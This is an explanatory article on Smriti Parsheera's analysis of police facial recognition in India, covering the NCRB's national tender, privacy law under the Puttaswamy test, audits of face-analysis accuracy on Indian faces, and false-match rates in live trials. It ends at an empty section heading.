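# Smriti Parsheera on facial recognition in Indian policing and the National Automated Facial Recognition System

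## Who is Smriti Parsheera, and what did India's national facial recognition tender propose?

Smriti Parsheera is an Indian lawyer and technology policy researcher who has written about facial recognition in India, particularly its use by police, since 2019. Facial recognition software compares measurements of a face in an image with stored images to verify or find a person's identity. After early posts at the Competition Commission of India and the United Nations Development Programme, Parsheera led the technology policy work at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, a research institute in New Delhi. While still in that post, they were also a fellow of CyberBRICS, a project based at FGV Law School in Brazil, according to CyberBRICS's *Smriti Parsheera*. They are now an independent researcher whose work extends beyond facial recognition. The Interledger Foundation's *Smriti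 Parsheera* lists their subjects as digital access, privacy and data governance, regulatory processes and digital public infrastructure.

Parsheera's views on it are in three texts. The first is a paper of December 2019, *Adoption and regulation of facial recognition technologies in India: why and why not?*, which The Leap Blog (2020) lists as Working Paper 05 of the Data Governance Network, a group of Indian policy researchers. The second is a condensed version of the paper, which Parsheera posted on the same blog on 3 January 2020 as *Facial recognition technologies in India*. The third, from 2021, is an audit of commercial face-analysis tools on Indian faces, written with Gaurav Jain. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) cites the audit as "1.4 billion missing pieces?", while The Legal Quorum's *Facial Recognition and the Right to Privacy in India* cites it as "Cinderella's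 shoe won't fit Soundarya".

### How a police face search works

Facial recognition software first picks out distinctive details of a face, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin, and turns them into a mathematical representation. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, calls this a face template and distinguishes it from a photograph because it keeps only the details that help tell faces apart. The software then compares templates for either verification or identification. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they say they are, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification is a one-to-many search that compares one face with every face in a database.

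Police mostly want facial recognition for identification. UK Parliament POST, the British parliament's science office, describes how UK police run a search after an incident. Officers take a suspect's image from a CCTV camera, a phone or social media. The software compares it with the more than 16.5 million reference images in the Police National Database and returns a list of the most similar faces. An operator checks the matches and passes them to the investigators, so a person decides whether any of them is the suspect.

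Both kinds of comparison can produce two types of error. A false negative misses a person who is in the database, and a false positive matches the wrong person. Parsheera argues that the harm depends on the setting. A false negative in a welfare scheme denies benefits to someone entitled to them, while a false positive in policing can expose someone to unwarranted investigation and harassment. One of Parsheera's examples is a drugs conviction in Florida. The accused was first on the software's list of probable matches, with "one star of confidence", and never got to see who else was on the list.

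### What the NCRB asked for in 2019

The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), an agency of India's Ministry of Home Affairs, invited bids for a national facial recognition system in June 2019 with a 172-page document titled *Request For Proposal To procure National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS)*. Parsheera calls the project the National Automated Facial Recognition System, or NAFRS, which helps distinguish it from the Delhi Police system called AFRS.

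The NCRB said the system was meant to identify criminals, missing children and adults, dead bodies, and people whom the police have found but cannot name. A senior home ministry official told The Hindu that the primary objective was to trace missing children and identify unclaimed bodies. The tender's opening pages, however, are mostly about investigating crime and tracking criminals, and one benefit the NCRB expected for itself was a better ability to detect crime patterns across states.

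The winning bidder would have had to build a central web application in Delhi, open to every police station in the country. It had to match a suspect's photograph against images from:

- the passport database
- the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), which links police stations' records
- the Interoperable Criminal Justice System and prison records
- the women and child development ministry's Khoya-Paya portal for missing children
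- state or national fingerprint systems
- "any other image database available with police/other entity"

The system would receive photographs from CCTNS and other projects in all 36 states and union territories every 30 minutes. Police could also add pictures from newspapers, raids and public submissions to the repository of criminals.

The NCRB wanted live surveillance as well. The software had to capture faces from CCTV feeds, with no limit on the number of cameras, and raise an alert when a face matched a "blacklist", which the functional requirements do not define. It also had to search recorded video, including video from private organisations. A compulsory mobile app would have let an officer in the street photograph a face and get the result from the central server.

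The database was to hold 1 crore (10 million) images initially, expandable to 5 crore, and support 2,500 simultaneous users. A larger database produces more false matches. If, for illustration, the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, a search of 10 million images would return about ten strangers, and a search of 50 million about fifty. The NCRB seems to have known that the technology had limits. It acknowledged in the tender that face recognition has "reasonable accuracy under controlled conditions only" and recommended also using fingerprints or iris images to weed out duplicate records. Yet it required bidders to offer matching between CCTV images, which are not taken under controlled conditions, and to handle plastic surgery, make-up, beards and ageing.

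The tender's limits on use are mostly computer security measures, such as encryption, a separate login for each user and protection against intrusion. The database was to have partitions for criminals, missing persons, found persons, unidentified bodies and arrested foreigners. This might have kept the search for a lost child separate from a criminal inquiry, but the requirements do not confine a query to one partition. They also set no minimum seriousness for the offence under investigation and no deadline for the police to delete an image. Searches were to follow "authorized requests" from police stations, but the tender does not specify who would authorise them.

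### Parsheera's reading of the tender

Parsheera calls the last item in the list of databases a sweeping category and infers that "virtually each and every database in the country" could potentially be linked to the system. The wording supports this, since "other entity" has no obvious limit and could include a university or a private company that holds photographs. However, the clause describes a technical capability that the supplier must deliver, and it gives the police no legal right to anybody's records. A repository of 50 million images also could not hold the faces of some 1.4 billion people. Parsheera's reading is fair as a possibility, which is how they present it, but it would be too strong as a description of the system on its first day.

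Parsheera's second claim is that the design and scale of NAFRS make gradual mission creep clearly likely once the system exists. Mission creep is the spread of a system from its first stated purpose to others that nobody separately approved. Parsheera explains only briefly in the post how this could happen, and does not mention one route that the tender allowed. The supplier had to connect at least five outside databases, and the NCRB would handle any further connections as "change requests" during the years of operation and maintenance. A new source of faces could therefore be added through a routine contract change, with no new tender or public announcement.

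Parsheera raises the same worry about an earlier exercise. After a Delhi High Court order in April 2018, police reportedly identified close to 3,000 missing children by searching photographs of more than 45,000 children in children's homes. Parsheera calls the outcome positive but asks what happened to the data on the children who were not matched, and whether the police might use it in future criminal investigations. Parsheera offers no evidence in the post that the police had done so.

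Before the post appeared, the NCRB had sent a clarification in reply to a legal notice from the IFF, which published its response on 8 November 2019. Parsheera reports only that the project's scope may be "slightly narrower" than the tender indicates, and adds that creep would remain likely even if one believed this. Parsheera does not specify which databases or uses the NCRB ruled out.

Business Insider India reported a home ministry clarification that the technology would trace only people who feature in CCTNS. On 4 March 2020 G. Kishan Reddy, a junior home minister, gave a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, published as *Automated facial recognition system* (2020). He confirmed that the NCRB had approval to implement the system, denied that it would violate privacy, and said that it would use police records and be open only to law enforcement agencies. At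 that date the NCRB was still inviting bids for a system that would search passport photographs. The ministry's assurances did not match its specification, which is a decent reason for Parsheera's reluctance to rely on a clarification.

### From the first tender to 2026

Bids were originally due on 16 August 2019, but the NCRB repeatedly extended the deadline for "administrative reasons". Biometric Update's *India's NCRB extends facial recognition tender deadline for sixth time* reports a new deadline of 27 March 2020. Prospective bidders complained that the required standards, experience and certifications would exclude most Indian companies, according to Biometric Update's *Agency criticized for blocking Indian firms from national biometric facial recognition*.

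On 22 June 2020 the NCRB cancelled the tender and issued a revised one. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System* compares the two versions, and the main changes were these:

| | June 2019 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| CCTV | Faces captured from live feeds, with alerts | No new cameras and no connection to existing ones |
| Source databases | A named list, plus "any other image database" | "Dynamic police databases" |
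| Crime-scene images and videos | Not a separate source | A new source |
| Kinds of search | One-to-one and one-to-many | Also "N:N", with no stated use |
| International technical standards | Compliance required | Not mentioned |

On paper, the revised tender met much of Parsheera's objection, since it dropped the clause they had singled out and the live cameras. The IFF still argued that "dynamic police databases" was undefined and could be stretched, and that footage from crime scenes might bring CCTV back. Both points are reasonable, though the second concerns recordings of particular incidents, which is far less than a live feed from every camera. The IFF also treats a requirement to integrate with police "crime analytics solutions" as new, but the 2019 tender already had one. "N:N" may not be very new either. It usually means comparing one whole set of faces with another, and the 2019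 tender already provided for uploading photographs in bulk and checking them all against the database. The IFF could find no reason for dropping the technical standards, though complaints from Indian firms are one possible explanation.

More extensions followed. Biometric Update's *Bids for India's national biometric facial recognition system pushed back* reported a tenth extension, to 27 August 2020, and the IFF later recorded a deadline of 8 October. It put the budget at Rs 308 crore, or 3.08 billion rupees. That figure may cover more than facial recognition, because the NCRB's 2019 tender gives Rs 308 crore as the total for the second phase of CCTNS, in a passage about mobile terminals for police stations.

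The record of the tender is sparse after October 2020. Anushka Jain, then policy counsel at the IFF, filed an information request, *RTI to NCRB on AFRS*. She asked for the tender's status and the list of bidders, and asked whether the NCRB had assessed the effect on privacy. The IFF marks the request as answered but does not publish the reply with it.

Meanwhile, the NCRB has built a system that overlaps with the plan. Parliament passed the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act in 2022, and the bureau said it would roll out face matching at around 1,300 locations, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act (CrPI)*, a guide for civil service candidates. On 19 June 2026 the home minister, Amit Shah, launched an NCRB application named CrPI after the Act. In the release from the Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), Shah names facial recognition, fingerprints, iris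 scans and DNA as means of matching suspects. The release does not specify what CrPI contains or mention NAFRS.

The available descriptions of what CrPI contains come from other exam-preparation sites, which are weak sources. PWOnlyIAS's *Abhigyan App* describes it as a single platform for fingerprints, facial recognition, iris scans and DNA records, and Vajiram & Ravi's *Police Begin Collecting DNA Records Under the CrPI Act* adds that police can match a photograph from a crime scene immediately. The Wire provides stronger evidence that a central database is in use. It reported in 2026 that the NCRB's database had taken in more than 100,000 DNA records of suspects in five months.

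If the descriptions of CrPI are right, the NCRB now has a national face search of roughly the kind it wanted in 2019. It is unclear whether that search is NAFRS under a new name, whether the bureau ever awarded the 2020 contract, who bid for it, or whether any supplier delivered a system. Nobody can check Parsheera's prediction of mission creep in NAFRS until there is a documented NAFRS in operation.

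## What legal authority and safeguards does Parsheera say police use requires?

In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court of India ruled unanimously that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The conditions under which the state may limit this right are known as the Puttaswamy test, after K.S. Puttaswamy, the retired judge who brought the case. Parsheera wants the law to require police to meet this test every time they use facial recognition, so that citizens do not have to sue to enforce it.

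### The Puttaswamy test

The nine judges wrote six opinions, which Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2017) compare in *An Analysis of Puttaswamy*, co-written by Parsheera, to identify what a majority agreed on. Justice Chandrachud, writing for four judges, set three conditions: a law must exist, the state must have a legitimate aim, and the means must be proportionate to that aim. Justice Kaul, writing alone, set similar conditions, providing the fifth vote needed for a majority. He also wanted the action to be "necessary in a democratic society" and asked for procedural guarantees against abuse. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that these additions are not part of the majority view, and expect the strictness of the test to vary with the interests at stake.

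A year later, five judges ruled on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and the majority made proportionality more exact. In the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), it checked that a statute existed and then went through four stages:

1. The measure must have a legitimate goal.
2. It must be a suitable means of reaching that goal.
3. There must be no less restrictive alternative that works equally well.
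4. It must not have a disproportionate impact on the person whose right it limits.

Scroll.in traces these stages to *Modern Dental College*, a 2016 ruling. The third stage is the hardest to apply because an alternative is rarely exactly as effective as the challenged measure. Bar and Bench's *Proportionality Test for Aadhaar* describes the approach, in which a court determines how each measure would affect the right, then judges overall whether an alternative is preferable.

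### Does a police face search pass?

In 2019 the NCRB told the IFF that its system would run on CCTNS, the network of police records, and that a 2009 Cabinet note was the legal basis for CCTNS. It did not cite an Act of Parliament. D'Cunha, in *NCRB finally responds to legal notice on facial recognition*, replied for the IFF that a Cabinet note is a record of proceedings and not a statute. Marda (2020), in *View*, made the same objection.

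They are right, because Parliament does not vote on a Cabinet note and ministers can replace it without asking anybody. The Aadhaar ruling also suggests how strict the Court can be. The majority struck down a provision that let companies check people's identity through Aadhaar under a contract, because a contract is not a law. A Cabinet decision made ten years before the tender is hardly a better substitute for a law.

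According to The Wire's *Govt Extends Bidding Deadline for Facial Recognition Project a Third Time* (2019), the home ministry argued that the system only "automates the existing Police procedure" of matching suspects' photographs with stored images. By that reasoning, if an officer may look through an album of mugshots without a special Act, a computer shouldn't need one either. But the two differ, mostly in scale. An officer with an album cannot compare a stranger with 10 million people in a few seconds, or do it again for everyone else in the picture. The ministry's argument has some force for a search of a small file of convicted people, but very little for a search of passports.

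Police will nearly always pass the test of a legitimate aim, since finding a suspect or a missing child is plainly legitimate. But a legitimate aim is not enough. Marda cites a 2019 Bombay High Court ruling that the state cannot simply invoke law and order or security, and must show that its action is proportionate.

The Internet Freedom Foundation argues that NAFRS does not serve its aim because no facial recognition is completely accurate. That standard is too strict, since police may interview eyewitnesses, who are not completely accurate either. In the Aadhaar case, the majority accepted the operating authority's claim of 99.76% biometric accuracy and refused to stop the scheme over the people it might exclude. Judges who take that approach would probably accept a face search that produces useful leads, though errors in policing do a different kind of harm.

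Whether a less intrusive means would do depends on the search. Suppose police have a clear still of a robber. They could compare it with photographs of people convicted of robbery, of everyone ever arrested, or of every passport holder. If the narrowest search would work about as well, the wider ones fail this test. For an unidentified body, there may be no narrower search worth trying, and the dead person has little privacy to lose. These differences are a good reason to apply the test case by case, as Parsheera wants, because a single approval for the whole system would cover all of these searches.

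**Do the gains outweigh the harm?** The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) draws on the part of the Aadhaar judgment that rejected compulsory linking of bank accounts, where the Court objected to treating every resident as a suspicious person. The IFF applies this objection to police who collect the faces of everybody at a crime scene. The objection fits a search of all passport photographs much better, because the people at a crime scene are few and may be witnesses.

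The government could reply that the Court upheld most of Aadhaar, a far larger biometric database than the NCRB's. But the majority reasoned that Aadhaar did not create a surveillance state because a check returned only "yes" or "no", the authority did not learn where or why the check took place, and the law prohibited merging the separate stores of data. Police, by contrast, use face searches to find out who somebody is and often where they were. Each search compares one face with many and draws on records from several places.

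Justice Kaul's procedural guarantees may not bind later courts, but the Aadhaar majority wanted something similar. It struck down a rule that let a joint secretary, a senior civil servant, authorise disclosure of Aadhaar data for national security, and asked that a higher-ranking officer decide instead, preferably together with a judicial officer. The NCRB offered much less in 2019. It promised that a standard operating procedure would prevent discrimination, but an agency can rewrite a procedure it wrote itself. By D'Cunha's account, it answered questions about proportionality by pointing to device security and controls on unauthorised access, which don't stop an authorised officer from running a search without good reason.

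### Parsheera's argument

Parsheera argues that India needs a robust data protection law before the state or companies adopt any facial recognition. She considers facial data among the most sensitive because people cannot change their faces or easily keep them out of view. India had no data protection law in January 2020. The Information Technology Act of 2000 and its rules classed biometric data as sensitive, but the duties applied only to "body corporates", which left out most government agencies.

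The government had just introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 (PDP Bill), which covered the state as well as companies. It required explicit consent for the use of biometric data unless a law or court order authorised that use. It also required certain organisations to assess the risks before processing such data on a large scale. On policing, however, Parsheera found the bill "a sweeping departure" from the draft submitted in July 2018 by an expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge.

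The Srikrishna draft exempted police from many duties but still required processing to be fair, reasonable, and "necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. The ordinary rules, such as consent and limits on use, would normally still have protected victims and witnesses. The PDP Bill removed all these safeguards for the prevention and investigation of offences. It also let the government exempt whole agencies on grounds such as public order. Parsheera worried that police could use the exemption to identify peaceful protesters who had broken an order against assembling.

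Parsheera does not think the Bill could have made such use constitutional. Mass deployment would "still fall foul" of Puttaswamy, because an ordinary statute cannot override a fundamental right. Parsheera objects that the Bill leaves citizens to challenge the use in court. If the statute had included the words "necessary and proportionate", police would have had to ensure proportionality "in each and every case".

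A statutory duty might make less difference in court than it seems, because the Bombay ruling that Marda cites already makes the state demonstrate proportionality once somebody has brought a case. Its absence matters more before a case reaches court. People have to know about a search before they can challenge it, and Parsheera notes that they mostly have no information about when or why anyone uses facial recognition on them. They also need a lawyer, and may wait years for a judgment. A statutory duty would apply on the day of the search, whether or not anyone found out. An officer could still write "necessary and proportionate" on every request, but a supervisor or a court would at least have a written reason to check.

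Parsheera argues that even a good data protection law would be insufficient. It would cover data privacy and some transparency, but it would not address the wider threat to civil liberties or errors and bias, or make vendors disclose how their systems perform. Parsheera therefore asks for a further framework, "in all cases", to judge whether facial recognition is suitable and proportionate in a given setting and to measure the risks. The post does not specify whether this framework should be a separate Act, who would apply it, or whether police would need permission before a search. These are big omissions because the answers determine whether the framework restrains anyone. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, says rules would need to cover, among other things, how long to keep data, limits on purpose and ways to obtain redress.

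### What Parliament enacted

The government withdrew the PDP Bill in August 2022. Two Acts now matter most for police face searches, and neither mentions facial recognition.

The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022, in force since August of that year, gives the NCRB a much stronger claim to legal authority than the Cabinet note. Section 2 includes photographs among the "measurements" that police may take, along with fingerprints, iris scans and biological samples. Section 3 lets police take them from anyone convicted of or arrested for an offence, or held under a preventive detention law. Section 5 lets a magistrate order any person to give measurements to help an investigation. Section 4 directs the NCRB to store these records, process them with other crime records and share them with law enforcement agencies.

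A court could well find that the Act covers a search of a suspect's picture against photographs of people whom police have arrested. The Act is harder to read as authorising searches of passport photographs or cameras that scan a crowd, because the people in those pictures have not given "measurements" to anyone. Parsheera's objection that police lack a law authorising facial recognition is therefore somewhat weaker for searches of arrest photographs, but it still holds for these other uses.

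The Act protects proportionality much less. It allows police to photograph anyone they arrest, however minor the offence. Section 4 lets the NCRB keep the records for 75 years. If a person with no earlier conviction is released without trial, discharged or acquitted, the bureau must destroy the records once all appeals are over, unless a court or magistrate directs otherwise. Under the rules made in September 2022, the person must apply to a designated officer to have the records destroyed. Here too the burden is on the citizen, and someone who has just been acquitted may not know they need to apply.

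The other law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act), which repeats the omission that Parsheera criticised in the PDP Bill. Section 17(1)(c) exempts processing for the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of any offence from nearly all the Act's duties and from the rights it gives individuals. The words "necessary and proportionate" do not appear in the exemption. Police would still have to take reasonable security measures against data breaches. Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt whole state agencies from the Act on grounds that include public order and the security of the state. In an August 2026 column, *Surveillance without statute*, Singh singles out this power and calls for a dedicated law.

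The DPDP Rules of November 2025 limit the state to the personal data it needs when it hands out subsidies, licences and similar benefits, but they place no such limit on criminal investigations, including those that use facial recognition.

Most of this is not yet in force. Under the timetable the government notified with the rules, the main duties, the rights of individuals and section 17 take effect only in May 2027. Until then the older rules for companies still apply, and on that timetable the police in December 2026 have no general data protection law to comply with or claim exemption from. Parsheera's January 2020 description is still accurate on this point.

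When section 17 takes effect, it will only remove duties under data protection law. It will give police no power to search anybody's face, so it cannot serve as the law that Puttaswamy requires, and police will still need authority from the 2022 Act or a new one. *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* (Sinha, 2024) described a "relative regulatory vacuum" seven months after Parliament passed the DPDP Act, and in July 2026 Kava and Karunakaran's *Explained* reported that India still had no dedicated law on facial recognition. In August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to Delhi Police's use of the technology on protesters (Hindustan Times, *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition*, 2026), so it may soon have to decide how much the lack of such a law matters.

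### A moratorium or regulated use

Parsheera says the law should come before deployment, which would amount to a pause until that law exists. The IFF explicitly asked for a pause in November 2019. According to D'Cunha, it demanded that the NCRB withdraw the tender and that the government halt all privacy-invading projects until a data protection law and authority existed.

The best reason to stop first is that some of the damage is hard to reverse. The Internet Freedom Foundation argues that fear of identification would deter people from protesting, and this could happen even if the software made no mistakes and the police arrested no one. A pause also gives the government a reason to legislate, which it mostly lacks while police can use the technology without a law.

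The IFF's 2019 condition was too easy to meet. India now has a data protection Act and a Data Protection Board, and once the Act's remaining sections take effect, the government could say it has done what the IFF asked, even though the Act exempts police from nearly all its provisions. Parsheera's condition is better on this point because they also specified what the law should contain. A permanent ban would avoid the problem, but it would also stop police from using facial recognition to trace lost children or identify the dead, the uses with the strongest case. Parsheera called the Delhi search for missing children a positive outcome, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on all police use.

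A narrower pause is possible. *Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Indian Law Enforcement* (2021), a working paper from the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, opens with a call by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition at peaceful protests until states could show transparency, oversight and human rights checks. This would halt the use that most threatens political freedom while still allowing police to use the technology to search for lost children.

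Vidhi's researchers have mainly pressed for legislation. In *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition*, Jauhar and Vipra (2022) urged the state of Telangana to consider "meaningful legislative reform" while a court case over police use there was pending. Legislation is attractive because it can set rules for every police station in advance, while a court usually rules on the deployment before it. Policing is also a state responsibility under India's Constitution, so a state can legislate without waiting for Parliament. Jauhar and Vipra thank Parsheera for detailed comments in an earlier Vidhi paper, *Private Sector Provision of Facial Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement in India* (2021), but this does not make the paper's recommendations Parsheera's.

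NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, took a more favourable view of the technology. Its draft discussion paper *Responsible AI for All* (2022) used facial recognition as the first test of seven principles for responsible AI. NITI Aayog aimed to reduce AI's risks while seeking its benefits "for the largest number of people". Testing the principles this way is sound, because principles often turn out to be vague when an agency has to apply them. Biometric Update's *Think tank calls for privacy safeguards on use of facial recognition systems* reports that the paper focused particularly on Digi Yatra, a scheme for boarding flights with a face scan. Digi Yatra verifies passengers who have signed up, so it gives police little guidance on when they may identify someone who has not.

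The most detailed proposal for regulated police use comes from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru. Madhukumar and Parthasarathy (2025), in *AI-Based FRT in Policing*, propose a statutory regulator that would approve training and test data, set maximum error rates and certify each product before any police force could buy it. Certificates would last two or three years. An officer would have to verify every match before police acted on it, and each force would publish a yearly report on its software, its accuracy and the cases where it was used.

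Much of this is sensible, and it is far more specific than anything in Parsheera's post. A national laboratory with realistic CCTV images could test vendors' claims, which a local police force cannot easily do. The evidence of benefit is thin, however. Madhukumar and Parthasarathy write that technologies like facial recognition could cut crime by 30 to 40 per cent, but their source is a 2018 trade-press article about smart cities in general. They also put their "independent" regulator under the Ministry of Home Affairs, which runs the NCRB and controls Delhi Police, both of which the regulator would have to check.

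The proposal also leaves out most of what the Puttaswamy test requires. It does not restrict face searches to serious offences, limit the databases that police may search or require anyone outside the police to approve a search. A force with certified software could scan a peaceful crowd every day and still comply with the proposal if an officer checked the matches and the force mentioned the scans in its yearly report. Parsheera considers good technical performance a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition for deployment, and the framework they want would have to allow a use to be refused even when the software works.

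## Would more accurate facial recognition answer Parsheera's objections?

More accurate software would answer only some of Parsheera's objections. It would put fewer innocent people under investigation. Parsheera wrote in January 2020 that advances in technology might overcome many of the problems with accuracy and reliability, and cited 2018 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which the best algorithms came "close to perfect recognition". But error rates in one scenario ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than fifty per cent, depending on the developer, so the benefit to a suspect in Delhi would depend on which software the police bought.

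Parsheera's objections about privacy and protest would apply even if the software were perfect, and more accurate software would make it harder to protest anonymously. Parsheera cites Hong Kong, where masked protesters pulled down lamp posts fitted with surveillance equipment and the government responded with measures against masks. Those measures also affected people who cover their faces for religious or practical reasons. The protesters were presumably more afraid that a camera would recognise them correctly than that it would make a mistake.

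Accuracy still matters to whether a search is proportionate. A search that nearly always identifies the right person does more good and less harm than one that regularly identifies the wrong person, so a court should be readier to accept it. This is compatible with Parsheera's view that good performance is necessary but not sufficient, though Parsheera doesn't specify what error rate would be good enough.

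### The audit with Gaurav Jain

Parsheera modelled her test on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran commercial software on photographs of African and European parliamentarians. The software misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The photographs included no Indian parliamentarians. In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, Jain and Parsheera (2021) applied a similar method to Indian faces.

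They collected 49,346 entries from the Election Commission of India's website, which publishes candidates' photographs, ages and genders. Removing duplicates and faulty entries left the faces of 28,646 men, 3,524 women and 14 people registered as third gender, 32,184 in total. The candidates came from every state and union territory and were aged 18 to 100. Most of the pictures were front-facing portraits with even lighting and a plain background, which are much easier to analyse than CCTV images.

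Jain and Parsheera ran the photographs through Amazon's Rekognition, Microsoft Azure's Face, the Chinese tool Face++, and FaceX, which is made in Bengaluru. They included FaceX because earlier research suggested that algorithms do better on faces from the region where they were developed. Each tool had to find the face, classify its gender and estimate its age. Jain and Parsheera then compared the tools' gender and age results with what the candidates had declared.

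Amazon did best at finding faces, failing on 0.05% of the photographs. FaceX failed on 865 of them, or 2.7%, and Microsoft on 3.17%, or just over a thousand people.

All four tools made more mistakes with women than with men, and the gap was statistically significant for each. Face++ classified 14.68% of the women as men but made almost no mistakes with the men. The gap was 9.12 percentage points for FaceX and 2.14 for Amazon. Scroll.in's *Facial recognition technology isn't wholly accurate at reading Indian faces, find researchers* puts FaceX's error rate for men at 1.35%, which implies about 10.5% for women. Its averages for the four tools are half a per cent for men and more than 7% for women. None of the tools could classify the 14 third-gender candidates correctly, because "male" and "female" were the only possible outputs.

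Jain and Parsheera counted an age estimate as correct if it fell within ten years of the candidate's real age. Even so, the tools failed on 14.3% to 42.2% of faces, and with a two-year margin they failed on 71% to 84%. They tended to guess too young, especially for older people. FaceX did worst at the ten-year margin, possibly in part because it picks from preset age ranges and Jain and Parsheera had to use the midpoint.

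A 2019 audit that reused the *Gender Shades* photographs had found that Face++ had an error rate of only 2.5% for women. Jain and Parsheera, whose own audit found a higher rate, suspect that the company fixed the weakness that critics had publicised and left others alone. That is plausible, but the two audits used different photographs, which could explain some of the difference.

None of this gives an error rate for police searches. As Jain and Parsheera state, the audit did not test whether the tools could match two photographs of the same person. Software that mistakes a woman for a man may still match two pictures of her correctly, because matching compares templates and doesn't need a gender label. The findings are still indirectly relevant to policing, because software cannot search for a face it has failed to detect, and an officer who filters a search by gender could exclude the right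 person. Amazon and Microsoft had also stopped supplying facial recognition to police by then, though many other companies had not.

Jain and Parsheera acknowledge other limits. Election candidates are not a representative sample of Indians, and only 11% of the candidates were women. The audit also has no results by caste or tribe, because these could be inferred only from surnames or reserved constituencies, and both are unreliable. In a 2023 summary, also titled *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, Parsheera and Jain suggested that future audits should cover verification and identification.

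### Later audits

In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. Face++ correctly identified the gender of 99.8% of the men from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, but only 61% of the women. For women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, the figure was 90%. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems were more accurate than Face++ for women from the first four countries, at 88% and 82%, but still far less accurate than they were for the men.

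Accuracy depended heavily on the photographs. On a separate set of Indian portraits, Face++ was right 93% of the time. When Jaiswal and colleagues added heavy colour noise to the cricketers' pictures, it was right only 38% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. An error rate measured on one set of pictures is therefore a poor guide to performance on another, and an even poorer guide to performance on footage from a street camera at night.

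The same study supports Parsheera's expectation that accuracy would improve. Jaiswal and colleagues retrained DeepFace, a free open-source tool, with 16 photographs, one man and one woman from each country. In their test set, its accuracy for women from the four poorer cricketing regions rose from 30% to 89%, while its accuracy for men from those regions fell from 100% to 91%. A vendor could probably reduce this kind of bias cheaply.

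Regional differences within India are harder to check. For *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,200 faces spread evenly across the 28 states and eight union territories, then doubled the set with colour-altered copies. They used it to test models that link pictures with text, and a search for an "Indian person" returned a disproportionate number of faces from a few states, including Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu. This doesn't show that police software makes more false matches in Mizoram than in Rajasthan. An auditor would need at least two photographs of each person to test that, and the cricketer study had only one.

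### What a match is worth in a crowd

The London police trial that Parsheera cites did test matching. Fussey and Murray observed six deployments between June 2018 and February 2019 for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts, and alerted officers to possible matches.

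The software produced 46 alerts, and Fussey and Murray analysed 42 of them. They left out three that came before officers were in place to respond, and one that repeated an earlier match. Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 on sight and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, eight of whom the software had identified correctly.

Parsheera gives the result as 8 correct matches out of 46, "about 19 percent". Eight out of 46 is 17%; the 19% in the original is eight out of 42. This slip is minor. The bigger problem is that nobody checked the identity of the 20 people whom officers dismissed or lost, and some of those matches may have been correct. The true share could be from 19% to 67%, though it is probably nearer the bottom, since many of the dismissed matches were presumably wrong.

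The trial also gives reason to doubt that officers will catch the software's mistakes. Officers had judged all 22 matches credible before they stopped anyone, and they were wrong 14 times. Better matching would not have fixed the watchlist either, which was sometimes out of date. Cameras flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser ones.

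Fussey and Murray describe a dispute over how to count false positives. The two methods can give very different but correct rates for the same system. Campaigners divided false alerts by total alerts and concluded that 98% of British police matches were wrong. Others divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a tiny percentage because a camera may scan thousands of faces an hour.

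Suppose police scan 10,000 people, of whom 20 are on a watchlist and 9,980 are not. The software finds 18 of the 20 on the list.

| False positive rate | Wrong matches | Correct matches | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 1% | about 100 | 18 | 15% |

In the second case, a vendor could truthfully advertise that the software clears 99% of innocent people, even though most of the people it flags are innocent. The share of correct alerts depends on the crowd as well as the software. If only two people on the watchlist turn up and the software finds both, a false positive rate of 0.1% still produces about ten wrong matches, so only 17% of alerts are correct. The same product can be fairly reliable where police have good reason to expect wanted people and useless in an ordinary crowd. This is another argument for Parsheera's case-by-case test.

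Newer systems can have error rates well below 0.1%. Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* summarises a test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in which 400 volunteers walked past cameras in London and Cardiff, among crowds of more than 130,000 people. The software raises an alert when a face's similarity score reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged seven people, or about one in 18,500. At that rate, scanning the crowd of 10,000 would produce about one wrong match for every two scans.

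All seven wrongly flagged people came from ethnic minorities, and the test showed bias at a lower threshold of 0.56. Seven cases are too few to measure a difference between groups with any confidence, but they are a reason to ask who is wrongly flagged, even when very few people are.

### What Delhi's figures measure

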